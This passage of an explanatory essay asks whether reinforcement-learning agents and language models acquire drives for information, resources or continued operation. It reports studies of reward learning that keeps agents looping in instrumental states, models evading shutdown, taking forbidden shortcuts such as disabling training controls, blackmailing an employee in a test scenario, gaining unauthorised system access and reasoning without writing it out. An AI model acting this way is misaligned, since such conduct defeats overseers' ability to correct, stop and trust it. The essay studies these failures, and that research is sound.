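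The results also depend on what training could change. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the outer loop could pass on what worked only through a reward function, because every agent started with untrained behaviour. Rentschler and Roberts adjusted the network that chose the actions, so training could produce exploration without creating a reward for it. Most AI systems are more like Rentschler and Roberts' agents in this respect, because they keep their trained behaviour when people start using them. Animals are more like Zheng and colleagues' agents, since a young squirrel doesn't inherit what its mother learned.

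A further experiment could train a network like the Sokoban player on mazes with keys and chests. It could vary the share of mazes with surplus keys and the number of times the network processes each position before moving. Probes could show whether the network plans a use for each key before fetching it. If it fetched surplus keys without planning to use them, and took a new route to them when the usual one was blocked, a drive would explain its behaviour better than a habit or a calculation.

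## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A game can give its reward by a fixed rule, such as one point for each chest the agent opens. No rule that simple can identify a good answer from a language model, so engineers often have a program learn the reward from people. People choose between pairs of answers, the program fits a reward function to their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model to score well on that function. An AI system trained this way could also come to pursue a means for its own sake, even with plenty of memory and time to think, if people preferred the means because they knew what it would lead to.

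### How a means gets into the reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that mistakes vegetables for the end will cook more of them.

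Common methods of learning rewards are prone to this mistake because they assume that a choice depends only on what the options contain. People also consider what will probably happen next, so they choose partly by value, in the same sense that the foot of the oak had value for the squirrel. The program then records that value as reward.

A world with three states can show how much damage this can do. The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to an instrumental state (reward −1) and then to a terminal state (reward M, a large number). The terminal state always leads back to the common one. In the other two states the agent can stay or try to move, but a move out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε.

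Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, which is the best it can do. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except in the instrumental state, where it is M/20 = 5.

| Behaviour | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 105/102 ≈ 1.03 | 99/102 ≈ 0.97 |
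| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 5 | −1 |

The agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the instrumental state, stays there forever and gets the lowest possible true reward. With a learned reward of M/20, this happens whenever ε is below 1/19, whatever the size of M. When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, any learned reward above about 1 is enough to keep the agent there.

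Marklund and colleagues describe a learned reward r̂ that mixes true reward and value:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*.

Here r is the true reward, V* is the value of each state to an agent that acts as well as possible, and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the two are conflated in the learned reward. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the agent will stay in the instrumental state for ever if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the numerical example, the instrumental state's value is 97 higher than the common state's, although its reward is 1 lower, so a β of just over 2 per cent traps the agent.

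People's choices can easily produce a learned reward that mixes reward and value. Suppose a person compares two clips that start in the common state, one in which the agent stays there and one in which it reaches the instrumental state. The person prefers the second because a reward of 100 is now one step away. The program attributes this preference only to the states shown, so it learns that the instrumental state is worth 97 more than the common one. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

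Two conditions make an environment prone to this problem:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be much more widespread. They cite a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and finishing the level ended the game. It could therefore finish only once, but it could stand on the ladder for any length of time. With a learned reward, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

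An AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder might do something similar. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and later for longer. A reward learned from therapists' choices between transcripts might be high for each short success. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing the patient.

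This result is compatible with the experiment in which a forager did better with a reward for opening boxes. Singh and colleagues chose that reward for the fitness it produced, whereas a reward learned from people's choices has not been tested that way. The learned reward also differs from the shaping rewards that Ng and colleagues proved safe, which would give the agent no reward for staying in the instrumental state.

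### Language models that explore too little

Information is useful in more kinds of training task than stored resources or rank are, so a drive for information should be the easiest to find in language models. Some small models, however, have sought little information. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons with unknown average payoffs and let them press 50 times. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average, and the two larger ones tried six or seven. All three tried few new buttons after the first ten presses and kept choosing the best one they had found. When the models could not reason in writing before each press, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

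The largest model could usually work out which button to press but often failed to press it. Schmied and colleagues told it to use a standard method that adds a bonus to each button's average payoff, with a larger bonus for buttons it has pressed less often. The model's written reasoning identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pressed the right button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of those it had already tried. Unclear instructions probably don't explain this, since the model had correctly worked out what they required.

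Reinforcement learning made the smallest model explore more. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, then rose by about 12 percentage points to roughly half. This could be a new drive for information, but pursuit of the task also explains it, because the training rewarded high payoffs and an agent that tries more buttons is more likely to find a good one.

Part of the change may also have come from a weaker tendency to repeat past choices. Before training, the smallest model tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its record of past presses, a habit that Schmied and colleagues attribute to imitation of text in pretraining. When the record contained few repetitions, training cut the share of such choices from 70 to 35 per cent. Choices of buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far rose from 8 to 35 per cent. A model that copies less will press a greater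 variety of buttons even if it has no drive to learn what rewards they give.

Engineers could get more exploration by rewarding it directly. When Schmied and colleagues added a reward of 1 for pressing an untried button, the share of buttons tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This reward is an artificial version of the novelty bonus that sends a bird to a new bush. But two other changes improved the models' results without that reward. Models trained to imitate records of the standard method did about as well as the method itself. When the researchers doubled the length of the written reasoning allowed during training, the smallest model did as well as a trained model more than four times its size.

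The models improved most when they were forced to try every button once. The largest model then performed almost as well as the standard method, so it could use information well but had gathered too little on its own. These were small models from 2024, and the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026. They do show that a model that can use information well may still not seek it, and that training on reward doesn't always correct this.

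### Resources and staying switched on

When a language model takes resources it was not given, or avoids being shut down, there are several possible explanations. They predict different responses if an experimenter changes the situation:

| Explanation | Change that should reduce the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Say plainly what the model may not do |
| Pursuit of the task | Make the good useless for the task |
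| Imitation of human writing | Train the model on different stories |
| A standing want | Satisfy the want, or train against it |

The most informative change is to make the good useless, as with the squirrel's winter feeder. Giving the model clear instructions is less informative, because it may obey them and still have the drive, just as a hungry dog may leave a sausage on the table when its owner tells it to.

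In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied both. They gave ten models seven computer tasks of the kind an office assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. For example, a model could prevent a cloud service from slowing down by taking credits from another team, or save a training run by disabling the controls that were about to stop it. In another task, it could hide notes for its own use in later sessions, which is the closest parallel in these experiments to an animal storing food.

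The models took the shortcut in about 5 per cent of 1,680 runs. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. If training on reward generally produced drives for resources and continued operation, the behaviour should have been spread more evenly across the models.

When the rules permitted the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, the models almost never took it. A strong drive for the good itself should have led them to keep taking it, so pursuit of the task explains the result better. Shortcuts increased most when the official procedure could not succeed, which also fits this explanation. Raising the stakes made no difference. Vague rules made shortcuts somewhat more common, so unclear instructions probably explain some cases. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, clearer rules made shortcuts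 less common but did not eliminate them.

The models' written explanations support the same conclusion. In most cases where a model took the shortcut, it had tried the official procedure first, and it explained the shortcut in terms of what the task needed. But written explanations are becoming less reliable evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore act on a want that never appears in its transcript.

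The experiment could also have missed a weak drive. The behaviour was rare even when it was useful, and each condition included only three attempts per model at each task. The tasks were also short, so saving anything for later would have been of little use. Some models may have avoided the behaviour because they treated the task as a possible test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 transcripts, but it may not always show in a transcript.

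Results from experiments on shutdown are less uniform. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models a series of questions and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. A clear instruction to accept shutdown ended or nearly ended resistance in OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, but resistance remained common in xAI's Grok 4. Most of the other models showed little resistance.

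Unclear instructions are a good explanation for the behaviour of GPT-5 and o3. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite a follow-up analysis that traced much of the resistance in such tests to ambiguity. Grok 4's behaviour needs a different explanation, which may be pursuit of the task rather than a desire to keep running, since the model still had questions to answer and could answer them only if it stayed on. If it still prevented its shutdown after an experimenter removed the remaining questions, pursuit of the task would no longer explain its behaviour.

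Marklund and colleagues suggest how training could accidentally produce a drive to keep running. Suppose people want an AI to shut down, and they prefer transcripts in which it gets closer to doing so. A reward function learned from their choices may then reward each step towards shutdown. The AI can get no more reward once it has shut down, so it would get the most reward if it kept taking such steps without ever finishing.

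Pursuing a task can be dangerous even without a separate drive for access or resources. In 2026 Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to problems with the company's own operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic made this judgement before finishing its analysis, but it did not list a desire for access or resources among the causes.

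### Imitating the machines in stories

The best evidence for imitation comes from tests in which a model faces an ethical dilemma. In one fictional scenario, the model learns from company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Several models have blackmailed him. They often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from achieving the goal in their instructions, which suggests that they were pursuing the task.

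Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this reasoning is largely part of a story. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and included few situations in which the model acts on its own. They suggest that in such situations the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as a fictional AI would. Much of what it had learned about AIs probably came from science fiction.

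Researchers trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well. The model then misbehaved less in tests of blackmail and other misbehaviour, even though the stories did not target those behaviours. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour was partly attached to the character it had learned to play, unlike a squirrel's drive to bury nuts, which does not depend on a learned character.

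Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether reinforcement learning had taught the misbehaviour. They think it had not, partly because misbehaviour became less common as this training went on. But they ran that experiment in training environments aimed at preventing harm, which they had chosen as the most likely to help. The result does not show what happens when a model is rewarded for finishing long tasks, where staying switched on would be useful. The success of the stories doesn't show where the misbehaviour came from either, because training on good examples could suppress a want that had some other origin.

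### How far a trained trait reaches

A drive should affect behaviour in many situations, not just those that resemble training. No experiment described so far has tested this for a language model's wants, but Kutasov and colleagues tested it for good conduct. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Set sizes are in millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

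| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid misbehaviour | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss values | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

Models trained on similar dilemmas and models trained on advice could therefore score equally well, but training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, while training on advice did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test can come from a broad trait or from a response to one kind of situation.

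Other results are also mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a test that the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Lindsey, however, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be right, because Chen and colleagues selected the strongest methods and studied failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

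If wants generalize the way good conduct does, a model rewarded for reading documentation might seek information only in software projects. Even if that counted as a drive, it would be much narrower than the curiosity of a monkey that looks for new patterns on a screen it would never have seen in the wild.

Varied training makes a trait more likely to spread to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary conversations and made the instructions more diverse. The tools were useless in those conversations, but the model's conduct improved faster in scenarios where it had to act on its own. Engineers had to add this variety deliberately, whereas a tendency to seek information would get varied practice in ordinary training.
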